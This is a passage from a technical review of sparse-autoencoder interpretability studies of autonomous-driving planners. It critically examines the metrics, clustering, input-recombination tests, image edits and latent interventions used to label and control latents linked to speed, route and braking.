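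Here $n$ is the number of ego variables that vary in the data, and $r_{\ell v}$ is the Pearson correlation between latent $\ell$ and variable $v$ across all scenes. A score of 1 would mean that every variable has a latent that tracks it perfectly. The table gives this score and the probing score, which is explained below.

| Design | Latents | k | Ego correlation | Ego probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
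| TopK | 64 | 16 | 0.710 | 0.823 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 0.757 | 0.845 |
| TopK (selected) | 256 | 64 | 0.845 | 0.910 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 0.801 | 0.893 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 0.760 | 0.903 |
| Matryoshka | 64 | 16 | 0.475 | 0.760 |
| Matryoshka | 128 | 32 | 0.560 | 0.841 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 0.615 | 0.882 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 64 | 0.721 | 0.898 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 0.785 | 0.911 |

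The selected dictionary, with 256 latents, scores 0.845, while one with 1,024 latents and $k = 128$ scores 0.760. Motzkus and Bernhard think larger dictionaries spread the ego status over many latents, so no single latent tracks it well. For example, one latent might cover walking pace, another city speeds and another motorway speeds. Each would correlate only moderately with speed, but together they would encode it accurately.

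The table only partly supports this reading, because the two dictionaries differ in $k$ as well as in width. Widening the dictionary while keeping $k$ at 64 lowers the score to 0.801, which is about half of the drop, and the rest comes with doubling $k$. Larger dictionaries also don't always spread the ego status across more latents. Among the Matryoshka SAEs, the score rises with every increase in size, and the largest one scores higher than the TopK SAE with the same settings.

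A low score may not be a fault, either. Latents are never negative, so a latent can only follow acceleration in a straight line if it stays active in nearly every scene, from hard braking to hard acceleration. Consider a perfect braking latent, equal to the deceleration whenever the car slows and zero otherwise. If accelerations follow a normal distribution around zero, its correlation with acceleration is

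$$r = -\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)}} \approx -0.86$$

A latent that became active only in emergency stops would score much lower. The ego correlation therefore favours latents that track speed continuously, even though a useful braking feature may be active only when the car brakes. Because the correlation is with the car's present motion, a high score makes a latent a candidate for current slowing but doesn't show whether it is related to called-for or planned slowing.

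### Training probes on the whole code

If several latents share the information about speed, a linear probe can combine them. Motzkus and Bernhard trained one probe to predict the route command from the SAE's code, another to predict velocity and acceleration, and a third to recognise which driving scenario a frame came from. Their probing score is

$$S_{\text{probe}} = 0.5\,F_{\text{cmd}} + 0.5\,R^2_{\text{ego}} - 0.2\,\max(0,\; a_{\text{sc}} - a_{\text{random}})$$

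$F_{\text{cmd}}$ is the F1 score for the route command, averaged over left, straight and right with equal weight, so a probe that always predicts "straight" scores badly. $R^2_{\text{ego}}$ is the share of the variation in velocity and acceleration that the second probe predicts. The last term penalises memorisation, where $a_{\text{sc}}$ is the scenario probe's accuracy and $a_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. If the scenario probe is 10 percentage points more accurate than guessing, the penalty is 0.02.

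Motzkus and Bernhard held out entire driving logs for testing. A random split would put nearly identical frames from the same drive into both the training and the test data. But a probe that identifies logs can't be tested on held-out logs. It would always fail, because no classifier can identify a log that wasn't in its training data, and the penalty would always be zero.

The probing score barely changes between the selected dictionary (0.910) and the one with 1,024 latents and $k = 128$ (0.903). This fits the idea that the larger dictionary keeps the ego status but spreads it over more latents. The small difference may not come from the ego status, since a rise of less than four percentage points in scenario recognition would produce it.

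High probing scores are easy to get, however. The smallest Matryoshka SAE explains only 1.3% of the variance in GTRS's activations, yet its probing score is 0.760. Speed and route can evidently remain readable in a code that has lost nearly everything else. Motzkus and Bernhard also don't report a score for probes on the original activations, so it is unclear how much ego information each SAE loses.

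A probe also doesn't identify a single latent that tracks speed. It may combine dozens of latents, using positive and negative weights, even if none of those latents tracks speed individually. But if a linear probe can't predict acceleration from the whole code, no single latent will track acceleration well, which limits what labelling can achieve.

### The "car ahead" latents in GTRS

Looking at latents in groups saves labelling effort and can reveal shared meanings. Motzkus and Bernhard clustered the GTRS latents by how similarly they activate and viewed the top scenes of each cluster. One cluster covers intersections and lane markings, another covers straight roads, and a third covers driving behind other road users.

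Several latents respond to a car in front of the ego vehicle, but they differ in how sensitive they are to its distance, type and colour. In one scene, latents 170 and 191 responded to the same leading car at two different moments, and the car is visible in the camera input at both. Latent 38 responded to a car ahead on a particular kind of road layout.

"Car ahead" is a reasonable name for the group, but it omits distinctions that matter for braking. A planner should respond differently to a car five metres ahead than to one fifty metres ahead, and it needs observations from more than one moment to tell whether the gap is closing. Colour should rarely matter, so a latent that responds mainly to red cars may just reflect which cars appeared in a few logs.

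Motzkus and Bernhard then used the top ten scenes for each latent to estimate how strongly these latents influence each of GTRS's scoring heads. They found that the latents substantially influence every head, including those for lane keeping and the drivable area. They suggest that the car in front indicates where it is safe to drive and limits how far the ego vehicle can advance.

When they repeated the analysis for paths likely to hit the car ahead, the latents' influence on the two collision-related heads became much stronger. The label "car ahead" therefore describes the scene, while the latents' effect depends on which path GTRS is scoring. Renaming the group "braking" would be a mistake, since following another car at a steady speed would presumably activate it too.

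### Four clusters in the SMTS dictionary

Gagvani and colleagues clustered the SMTS latents by when they are active, ignoring how strongly. They used the 258 latents that remained after they had left out the very rare ones and the very common one. For each pair of latents A and B, they computed the correlation between the two on/off records:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

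Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of scenes in which each latent is active, and $p_{AB}$ is the share in which both are. Gagvani and colleagues linked two latents if $\phi$ was at least 0.35, and counted any connected set of three or more as a cluster. This gave four clusters with 161 latents in total, leaving 97 latents outside any cluster.

To interpret a cluster, they summed the values of its latents in each scene and took the 50 scenes with the highest totals. They labeled the cluster with the most common route command in those scenes and whether their mean speed was above or below average. A z-score gives the number of standard deviations from the average of all validation scenes.

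| Cluster | Latents | Label | Speed z-score | Braking z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 64 | Slow straight driving | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| C1 | 36 | Slow left turn | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| C2 | 34 | High-speed straight driving | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| C3 | 27 | Slow right turn | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The three slow clusters have almost the same speed z-score, probably because most cars in these scenes are standing still and speed can't fall below zero. Gagvani and colleagues also call the turning clusters "stopped" in one place. If the cars are stopped, "left turn" means that the car has a command to go left, perhaps while it waits at a junction, and C1 may contain no latent for the turning motion itself.

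The clusters are fairly stable when the threshold rises. At 0.40, they keep 43, 27, 29 and 23 of their latents, and two new clusters of three latents appear. A clustering method that needs no threshold assigns 94.3% of the latents to the same clusters. But at 0.20, weak links join 238 of the 258 latents into a single cluster.

That merged cluster also shows the weakness of another check. In all four original clusters, the top 50 scenes share one route command, which looks like strong evidence that each cluster has a clear meaning. The top 50 scenes of the merged cluster do too, although it mixes slow, fast and turning scenes. (With ten frames per second in the dataset, 50 scenes could also come from five seconds of one drive.)

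The SAE itself may make the clusters look more mutually exclusive than the information in the planner's activations is. Only 24 latents can be active at once, so more than half of the latents in C0 must be zero in any scene, and strong latents from one cluster can push those from another out of the top 24.

### Testing the 98.3% figure

The clustering recovers the route command with 98.3% accuracy. Gagvani and colleagues assigned each validation scene to the cluster with the highest mean activation, then labelled each cluster with the most common command among its scenes. This made C0 and C2 "straight", C1 "left" and C3 "right". The label was correct in 99.8% of straight scenes, 92.9% of left-turn scenes and 86.4% of right-turn scenes.

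The overall figure is so close to the figure for straight scenes because most scenes are straight. If $s$, $l$ and $r$ are the shares of the three commands, then

$$0.998\,s + 0.929\,l + 0.864\,r = 0.983, \qquad s + l + r = 1$$

The value of $s$ would be 78% if every turn were a left turn and 89% if every turn were a right turn. Xu and colleagues report roughly equal numbers of left and right turns in the dataset, which would put $s$ at about 85%, so always guessing "straight" would be right that often without an SAE.

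Balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies for the three classes, is a fairer measure. It is about 93% for the clusters and 33% for always guessing "straight". The clusters contain a lot of information about the route, but they miss about one right-turn command in seven.

Gagvani and colleagues call this recovery unsupervised. They used the commands only to name the clusters, not to form them, and naming four clusters leaves little room for overfitting. The choice of threshold matters more, because at 0.20, where there is a single cluster, the same procedure would label every scene "straight" and still score about 85%.

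Since the route command is an input to SMTS, the result mainly shows that the command remains readable after four transformer blocks.

### Braking has no cluster of its own

Gagvani and colleagues also describe the clusters as aligned with braking, but no cluster isolates braking. Strong braking appears in the left-turn and right-turn clusters, while braking is below average in both straight clusters. A general braking cluster should also include cars that slow down on a straight road, for example for a pedestrian. The labelling rule could not have produced a braking label, because it uses only the route command and the speed.

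The z-score of +2.00 in C1 may not mean that the cars are slowing down. In their intervention experiments, Gagvani and colleagues measure braking as the average deceleration the planner commands along the selected path. The motion model keeps the speed at or above zero, so the planner can command braking for a stationary car without changing the path. If the cluster statistics use the same measure, a car waiting to turn left could count as braking hard.

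A general braking latent might well exist and still fall outside every cluster. Suppose it is active in 20% of scenes, a left-turn latent is active in 10%, and the two are active together in 5%. Braking is then two and a half times as common in left-turn scenes as overall. But the correlation is only

$$\phi = \frac{0.05 - 0.2 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}} = \frac{0.03}{0.12} = 0.25$$

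which is below the threshold of 0.35. Unless other latents shared its pattern, the braking latent would be among the 97 without a cluster. Clustering by joint activity finds sets of latents that describe the same situation, and braking occurs in many different situations.

A cluster's label also doesn't necessarily apply to every latent in it. Suppose that, in ten scenes, latent A is active only in scenes 1 and 2, latent B in scenes 2 and 3, and latent C in scenes 3 and 4. A and B have a correlation of 0.375, as do B and C, so the method puts all three in one cluster, even though A and C are never active together. A could represent braking towards a queue, B creeping forward and C standing still, but all three would be labelled "slow straight driving".

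The SMTS dictionary contains an example of such a mismatch. When Gagvani and colleagues raised latents one at a time, latent 137 ranked first for control over braking, yet it belongs to C2, the cluster for high-speed straight driving. The top latents for curvature and sideways displacement, 118 and 326, belong to no cluster. An engineer who used the cluster statistics to find the braking latent would have looked in C1 or C3 and missed it.

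## Separating what the camera shows from what the model is told

The SMTS clusters recover the route command with 98.3% accuracy, but SMTS receives that command as an input, along with the car's recent speeds and accelerations. A latent named "turn left" or "slow" may therefore only copy one of these inputs. To find out, researchers have to vary the camera images, the command and the car's recent motion separately, because they change together in recorded drives.

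Gagvani and colleagues designed SMTS so that its query has to combine these inputs with the image, but the planner can still make little use of the image. If the history predicts the recorded path well, training rewards the planner for relying on the history.

### The ego-status shortcut

AD-MLP, a small network that receives ego status but no camera images, had already matched the best planners on nuScenes, but its inputs included the car's past positions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) questioned the use of those positions, which a human driver had produced, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their version, Ego-MLP, uses only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the driving command. They compared it with two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, and with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed. The table gives averages over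 predictions one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Displacement error | Collisions | Curb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight ahead | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

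VAD and UniAD without ego status have higher displacement error than the rule that always drives straight. Li and colleagues partly blame the dataset, because 73.9% of it is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. The last column, a measure they introduced, shows a benefit from cameras that the other two don't. Ego-MLP hits the edge of the road more often than VAD or UniAD with the same ego status.

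They then gave VAD blank images. Its object detection failed completely, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they halved the speed input and left the images intact, the error rose to 3.19 m. They conclude that ego status dominates the plan. But the blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and the curb collision rate from 2.47% to 3.71%, so VAD's plans did depend on the images. A large error after a false speed isn't a fault in itself, since a car can't change its speed instantly and any good plan has to start from the current speed.

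Later work has looked for the cause in the networks as well as the data. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame designs that mix ego status into the visual features early. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, processes the scene and the car's motion in separate branches and combines them late. With the speed input set to zero, its error on nuScenes rises from 0.47 m to 4.08 m, while VAD's rises from 0.61 m to 5.54 m. AdaptiveAD's error increases by fewer metres, but both errors grow about ninefold. In the closed-loop simulator Bench2Drive, the same change cuts VAD's success rate from 16.9% to 3.5% and AdaptiveAD's from 19.2% to 5.8%, so the dependence on the speed input also appears outside nuScenes and open-loop tests.

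If a model mixes ego status into its camera features early, a researcher who trains an SAE on those features might mistake a speed latent for a visual one. The official UniAD model, for example, uses ego status only when it builds its map-like view of the scene from the cameras, yet this alone reduces its displacement error from 1.03 m to 0.66 m. *S2Planner* (2026) avoids a similar confusion about whole models by describing its design as a "camera-and-ego-state planner" and noting that having no LiDAR doesn't make a method image-only.

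Displacement error is a poor guide to which inputs a planner uses. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the internal scene description of another planner, SparseDrive, to remove objects that could not physically affect the car. This changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 m, even though in some frames a single irrelevant object had shifted the plan as much as a relevant one. SMTS's average displacement error of 1.40 m on the Waymo validation set therefore reveals little about how much SMTS relies on the camera. Scoring the model on blank images, as Li and colleagues did with VAD, would be more informative.

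A network can also extract speed from video without using it much. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, asked vision-language models whether a car was stopped, slow or moving at moderate speed. Given five dashcam frames, one model, Qwen3-VL, had a macro-F1 score (the average F1 over the three classes) of 40.9 out of 100. Adding the true speed to the prompt raised this to 82.0. False speeds sharply reduced performance, so the models tended to follow the prompt without checking it against the video. Yet linear probes on the models' hidden states estimated speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, compared with 10.2 to 16.8 km/h for the written answers.

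SMTS receives a single camera image, so it can't measure speed from the change between frames. Motion blur or a motorway setting can indicate speed only roughly. A latent in SMTS that tracks speed closely therefore almost certainly relies on the ego history.

### Recombining pictures, commands and histories

Gagvani and colleagues tested how much the SMTS latents depend on each input by recombining those inputs. They took 9,000 validation frames, with 1,500 from each combination of route command (straight, left or right) and state of motion (moving or stopped). They ran the planner on each frame with all three commands and two artificial ego histories. One history describes a car standing still, and the other a car driving straight at a constant 5.96 m/s, the median speed of the moving cars in the validation set. This gave six runs per frame and 54,000 latent vectors.

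An analysis of variance splits each latent's value into parts:

$$z_{irh} = \mu + I_i + R_r + H_h + (IR)_{ir} + (IH)_{ih} + (RH)_{rh} + (IRH)_{irh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the latent's overall mean. $I_i$ is how much picture $i$ raises or lowers the latent, averaged over all commands and histories, and $R_r$ and $H_h$ are the corresponding effects of the route command and the history. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(IR)_{ir}$ is large if a left command has a different effect at a junction than on a motorway. Gagvani and colleagues squared each part, summed the squares over all runs and latents, and divided by the total.

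| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image | 14.3% |
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Intent × ego history | 16.9% |
| Image × intent | 7.2% |
| Image × ego history | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The three interactions with the image add up to 18.5%, so the image is involved in 32.8% of the variation. Gagvani and colleagues emphasise this figure, and it does rule out the possibility that the latents merely copy the command and the history. But 67.0% of the variation, about two thirds, doesn't involve the image at all. (The shares add up to 99.8% because of rounding.)

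That second figure overstates copying somewhat. Consider an invented latent that is active only when there is a red light and the car is moving:

| | Stopped history | Moving history |
|---|---|---|
| No red light | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | 0 | 1 |

The mean is 0.25 and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.75. The image, the history and their interaction each account for 0.25, so a third of the variation counts as an effect of the history alone, although the latent is never active without a red light. The history's share is much smaller for rare objects, and would be about 5% if only one picture in ten contained a red light. Latents of this kind can explain a large part of the 67% only if they respond to things that are common in the pictures.

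Gagvani and colleagues read the interactions as evidence that the latents combine the image with the other inputs, but the top-24 limit could also produce interactions. A picture that strongly activates several visual latents can push a "turn left" latent out of the top 24, which would appear as an interaction between image and intent even if the planner had simply added the two kinds of information together.

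The percentages also depend on the choice of inputs. A third of the runs use each command, whereas about 85% of the recorded scenes have a "straight" command. The command varies less in ordinary driving, so its share would probably be lower there. Neither of the two histories contains any acceleration, braking or turning. The test therefore can't show whether the braking latents just copy the car's current deceleration, because the model isn't given any deceleration to copy in any of the 54,000 runs.

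Many of the combinations are also unnatural. Of the six runs for each picture, only one has both the original command and the right state of motion. Another might pair a picture of a fast road with a car that has been standing still for four seconds, or a left command with a road that has no left turn. SMTS had little or no training on such inputs, and its latents may respond to them in ways they never would in real driving. This could raise or lower the image's share.

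The shares are totals over the whole dictionary. An image share of a third could mean that a third of the latents are mostly visual and the others mostly copies, or that every latent is a mixture. Gagvani and colleagues calculated the sums for each latent before adding them up, so publishing the per-latent sums would show which latents depend on the picture.

### Editing the picture

Image edits can test a particular latent against a particular object. Gagvani and colleagues automated the process in four steps, starting from the front-camera picture:

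1. An object detector lists the objects in the picture and their positions.
2. A vision-language model looks at the picture and the list, and proposes at most one change. It can only choose from a fixed set of changes to traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs, and should propose only plausible ones, such as a pedestrian where there is a crosswalk.
3. A diffusion editor, an image generator that follows written instructions, makes the change.
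4. The planner runs on both pictures with the same history and command. The SAE encodes the query after the last block in each case, and the difference in each latent is divided by that latent's usual spread over the validation set.

Out of 1,000 scenes, 615 received an edit. In the other 385, the vision-language model found nothing suitable or made an invalid proposal.

| Edit | Number |
|---|---|
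| Green light to red | 193 |
| Pedestrian added | 145 |
| Red light to green | 95 |
| Stop sign added | 46 |
| Other changes to lights, signs and pedestrians | 136 |

In the red-light example, a small set of latents changed strongly as the planner switched from continuing to stopping completely. Adding a stop sign to another scene changed a different set of latents and shortened the path. These latents can't simply be copies of the history or the command. This is better evidence about individual latents than the analysis of variance, and it concerns objects that matter for braking.

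The published failures show how such a test can go wrong. In one scene the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the surroundings and deleted parked cars. In another it added a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. In a third, a clear stop sign hardly changed the path. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits may lead to wrong conclusions about latents, but they don't report how many of the 615 were imperfect.

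An edit that looks perfect can still change more than its target. Diffusion editors usually regenerate the whole image, which can slightly alter textures, brightness and sharpness everywhere. A distant traffic light may cover only one or two of SMTS's 1,024 image patches, while a faint change in texture across the image affects all of them. The editor might also add a red glow to the road or brake lights to the car ahead. If it adds brake lights, a latent that responds to them would look like one that responds to red traffic lights.

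### Control edits

The simplest control is to have the editor redraw the picture without changing its meaning, for instance by asking it to make a green light green. Any latent that changes as much as it did in the red-light edit is probably responding to the redrawing. Another control is to copy only the traffic light from the edited picture into the original, using the object detector's position for it, so every other pixel stays the same. Having the editor turn a green shop sign of similar size red would test whether the latent responds to colour alone.

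The existing data already contain a partial control, because the editor also turned 95 red lights green. Suppose a latent rises by 0.9 when lights turn red and falls by 0.3 when they turn green. If the effects of the light and the editor simply add up, then

$$\text{light} = \frac{0.9 - (-0.3)}{2} = 0.6, \qquad \text{editor} = \frac{0.9 + (-0.3)}{2} = 0.3$$

A latent that responds only to the editing itself would rise by the same amount whether the light was turned red or green. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of edit come from different scenes, and cars at red lights are often already stationary. In the published examples, turning a light green lengthens the path, which a general effect of redrawing wouldn't explain.

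The choice of edits can also bias the test. Guo and colleagues tested whether planners stay stable when irrelevant objects disappear, and a method that had already masked those objects scored a perfect 1.00 on every planner by construction. The SMTS edits carry a milder version of this risk. Gagvani and colleagues concentrated on edits that should make the car stop, because the link between picture and behaviour was strongest there. They found weak agreement between edits and latent interventions, but averaged over "successful" edits without saying precisely what counts as success. If an edit had to change the path to count, the test would favour latents associated with braking. Choosing edits by picture quality alone, before running the planner, would avoid this.

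### Removing an input

Motzkus and Bernhard ran a simpler test on the iPad planner. They removed the rear camera, and none of the latents changed. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera, so small changes to its picture had no detectable effect on the output. They suggest that other planners trained on NAVSIM data may also ignore the rear camera.

This negative result rules out some labels for latents. No latent in iPad can represent a car approaching from behind if the planner can only see that car through the rear camera. The removal test therefore shows that "clear behind" would be the wrong label for a latent that is active before lane changes, even though its timing might suggest that label.

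Motzkus and Bernhard think iPad didn't learn to use the camera because its training data didn't require it, but the planner's design may also be responsible. iPad gathers image information around the car's predicted positions, which nearly always lie ahead. The complete absence of change fits this explanation, because a network that had only learned to give the camera little weight would normally still respond slightly to it. If the design is responsible, more varied training data might not help.

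Removal is harder to interpret when the latents do change, since the planner may be reacting to a black picture because it is unfamiliar. Removing ego status is harder still to interpret, because speed has no neutral value. A speed of zero means that the car is standing still, and in the experiment by Li and colleagues, VAD planned almost stationary paths when speed was set to zero. Replacing the speed with values from other, similar scenes would keep the input realistic while breaking its link with the picture.

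### What heatmaps can locate

To see which part of a picture a latent responds to, Motzkus and Bernhard made heatmaps with a method called concept relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the selected path and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the units in each layer according to how much they contributed:

$$\text{relevance of unit } i = R \cdot \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

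Here $R$ is the relevance divided among $n$ units, and $c_i$ is the contribution of unit $i$, its value multiplied by its weight. If two latents with contributions of 3 and 1 share a score of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. At the SAE, the method keeps the relevance of one latent, sets the rest to zero, and traces the remaining relevance back to the inputs. The result shows which pixels contributed to the score through that latent.

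This works best for compact objects. In GTRS, the maps for two "car ahead" latents highlight the leading car. But a latent may represent the layout of a whole scene, or its lighting or weather, which have no particular location. For some latents that respond to a concept being present, the map highlights everything except that concept. The convolutional layers in GTRS also produce a regular pattern in the backward pass that makes the centre of the picture look important, so a bright centre is weak evidence about any latent.

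A camera heatmap can be especially misleading for a latent that mostly copies ego status. If the colours are scaled to the brightest pixel, the map may look just as vivid when the camera contributes 5% of the relevance as when it contributes 95%. The method also assigns relevance to the ego inputs, so researchers could report how each latent's relevance is split between the camera and ego status. This would give a direct but approximate estimate of the split for each latent, whereas the analysis of variance measures it only for the whole dictionary.

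Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights the back of a car waiting at a junction, the latent may be responding to the car, its brake lights or its distance. Editing the image to switch off only the brake lights could show whether the latent responds to them.

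## Changing latents to see whether the plan changes

When the image editor turned a traffic light red, some SMTS latents changed and the planned path came to a stop. But the edit changes the whole query, so the planner may have relied on some other part of it. A latent intervention tests more directly whether a latent affects the path. It keeps all inputs the same, sets one latent to a new value, decodes the altered code into a query, and reruns the rest of the planner. If the path changes, the planner depends on that latent's direction in the query, at least in those scenes.

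### Raising one latent at a time in SMTS

Gagvani and colleagues ran this test on the query after the last block. They raised latent $j$ by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 steps of size $s_j$, with $\alpha$ as the number of steps:

$$z_j^{\text{new}} = z_j + \alpha\, s_j$$

$$s_j = \max\big(\text{SD}_j,\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{mean}_j,\; 0.05\big)$$

$\text{SD}_j$ and $\text{mean}_j$ are the latent's standard deviation and mean over the scenes in which it is active. The other two terms keep the step from becoming tiny when the latent's value barely varies across those scenes.

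In the invented example with four entries, "slowing" had a value of 0.8 and "turning left" 0.6. With a step of 0.2 and $\alpha = 2$, "slowing" rises to 1.2, and the rebuilt normalised activation becomes $(0.9, 0.3, -0.3, -0.9)$ instead of $(0.7, 0.1, -0.1, -0.7)$. Reversing the normalisation gives $(12, 6, -2, -6)$, compared with the original activation of $(10, 4, 0, -4)$. The planner then computes its paths from the new vector.

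The reference run, with $\alpha = 0$, also passes through the SAE, so the reconstruction error is present in both runs and doesn't count as an effect of the latent. But the results apply to SMTS with an SAE inserted, which may drive somewhat differently from SMTS alone.

Gagvani and colleagues tested each latent in the 64 validation scenes where it is most active. Because the latent is already near its maximum there, raising it by two steps will often push it beyond any value it reaches in recorded driving. In the example, the normalised activation grows from length 1 to 1.34, although the SAE was trained only on activations of length 1. We may learn little about normal driving from how the planner responds to such a query.

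The experiments only increased latents, because latents can't be negative. An active latent can still be lowered to zero, though. Raising a latent shows whether it can add braking, while zeroing it in a scene where the planner brakes shows whether the braking depends on it. A latent could add braking when raised but make no difference when zeroed, if other latents carry the same information.

### The controllability score

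After each intervention, Gagvani and colleagues recorded six statistics: the selected path's final sideways displacement, average curvature, braking and acceleration, the gap between the two best proposal scores (score margin), and how widely the 50 proposals spread. For each latent and statistic they then computed

$$\text{controllability} = |E| \times |R| \times C \times Q$$

- $E$ is the effect size, the average change in the statistic between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$, in standard deviations over the validation set.
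- $R$ is monotonicity, the rank correlation between the four levels of $\alpha$ and the statistic, averaged over scenes.
- $C$ is consistency, the share of scenes that follow the average direction of the effect, with a rank correlation above 0.5 in that direction.
- $Q$ is selectivity, the share of the latent's total effect on all six statistics that falls on this one.

Latent 137 has the highest score for braking. Raising it by two steps increased braking by 0.715 standard deviations on average, and braking went up in all 64 scenes:

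$$0.715 \times 0.941 \times 1.000 \times 0.715 = 0.481$$

Its effects on the other five statistics total only about 0.285 standard deviations. The table lists the best latent for each statistic except acceleration, for which Gagvani and colleagues don't name one.

| Statistic | Latent | Effect size | Monotonicity | Consistency | Selectivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | +0.715 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.481 |
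| Curvature | 118 | +0.472 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.736 | 0.113 |
| Sideways displacement | 326 | +0.431 | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.330 |
| Score margin | 228 | +3.028 | 0.959 | 0.828 | 0.599 | 1.440 |
| Proposal spread | 250 | +0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.410 |

Changing latent 326 moves the end of the path sideways in the same direction in 61 of its 64 scenes. Changing latent 118 has a consistent effect on curvature in only 41 scenes, partly because the curvature statistic divides changes in heading by the distance covered, so a tiny wobble in the path of a nearly stationary car counts as a sharp bend. The statistic also ignores the direction of the bend, so this evidence doesn't justify labeling latent 118 "turn left" or "turn right".

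Latent 228 has the highest score in the table. It makes the planner's first choice stand out more clearly from its second, but it doesn't control an action.

Raising latent 137 makes the planner brake, which is odd because the latent belongs to the cluster for high-speed straight driving. Perhaps it represents driving too fast for the situation, which would explain the braking. Or the planner may brake only because the intervention pushes the latent outside its normal range. Comparing recorded scenes at equal speeds could help to decide. If latent 137 is higher when the planner brakes, the first explanation becomes more likely.

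The intervention also doesn't show whether braking increases because all 50 proposals become slower or because SMTS selects a slower one. Giving the altered query to only the proposal network, or only the scoring network, would separate these effects.

### How impressive is a high score?

Gagvani and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Adding a random vector of the same length to the query, instead of a latent's direction, would also tend to make braking rise or fall steadily with $\alpha$, because small changes to a network's activations often have roughly proportional effects on its output. Monotonicity would then be high even though the direction has no meaning. Consistency could be high too, partly because many of the 64 scenes may be near copies from the same drive.

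A large effect and high selectivity are less likely to arise by chance. A direction that affected all six statistics equally would have a selectivity of 1/6, far below latent 137's 0.715. But latent 137 is the best of the 340 latents that are ever active, so it should be compared with the best of 340 random directions.

Of those 340 latents, 254 score above 0.01. This threshold is low, because a latent that changes every statistic by a tenth of a standard deviation, steadily and in every scene, scores $0.1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1/6 \approx 0.017$. The 68 latents that score above 0.1 are more interesting. With perfect monotonicity and consistency, a latent can reach 0.1 with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if half of the total effect is on one statistic.

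Gagvani and colleagues also used the sweep to test whether correlations in recorded driving predict the effect of an intervention. For each of 270 latents active in at least 64 scenes, they compared the latent's natural correlation with a statistic to the effect of raising the latent on that statistic.

| Statistic | Same direction | Correlation between the two measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.686 |
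| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 |
| Score margin | 58.1% | 0.233 |
| Proposal spread | 61.5% | 0.231 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 |

An engineer who relied on recorded correlations would predict the wrong direction of the effect on braking for more than four latents in ten. The correlation of 0.434 suggests that predictions are more reliable than this for latents strongly associated with braking in the recorded data, since many of the mismatches may involve latents whose association or effect is close to zero.

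### Responding to a red light and causing a stop

Gagvani and colleagues next compared the interventions with their image edits, using two numbers for each latent. The first is the latent's average change when the editor turns a green light red, adds a stop sign or adds a pedestrian. The second is the change in braking when they raise the latent directly. If the latents that respond to a red light also make the car stop, the two numbers should agree.

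The two measures agree only weakly. Among the latents that responded most to each edit, the signs matched in 61% of cases and the correlation was $r = 0.172$, so the measures share about 3% of their variance ($r^2 \approx 0.03$). The 61% may not be far above chance. If 70% of these latents rise under the edits and 70% of the interventions increase braking, unrelated signs would match in $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of cases.

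The abstract describes "predictable, monotonic changes in planner outputs including lateral displacement, curvature, and braking". The results for latents 137 and 326 fit this description, but the curvature results do not, since even the best latent for curvature has a monotonicity of 0.509. The limitations section gives a more careful account, in which some visually responsive latents "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

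The low correlation means that a latent's response to a red light is a poor guide to its effect on braking. The latents that respond to red lights may still influence the planner, because the two measurements come from different scenes and imperfect edits add noise to one of them. The planner may also need several latents to change together before it stops, in which case raising only one would do little.

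Combining the two experiments would be more informative. A researcher could run SMTS on the red-light picture while holding one latent at its value from the green-light picture. If the planned path moved forward again, the red light would have stopped the car at least partly through that latent. If the car still stopped, the other latents would have been enough to stop it.

A similar gap exists in language models. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models. They scored each SAE on how well a judge could describe its latents in words, and on how well raising those latents brought the described concept into the model's answers. The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also gave better control about 65% of the time. When they selected the latents with the largest effects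 on the model's next-word predictions, control improved considerably, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

These figures compare whole SAEs, whereas $r = 0.172$ compares individual latents. Both still suggest that anyone who wants to control a model should choose latents by their measured effects, since a clear label helps little with that choice.

### Tracing GTRS's scores to latents

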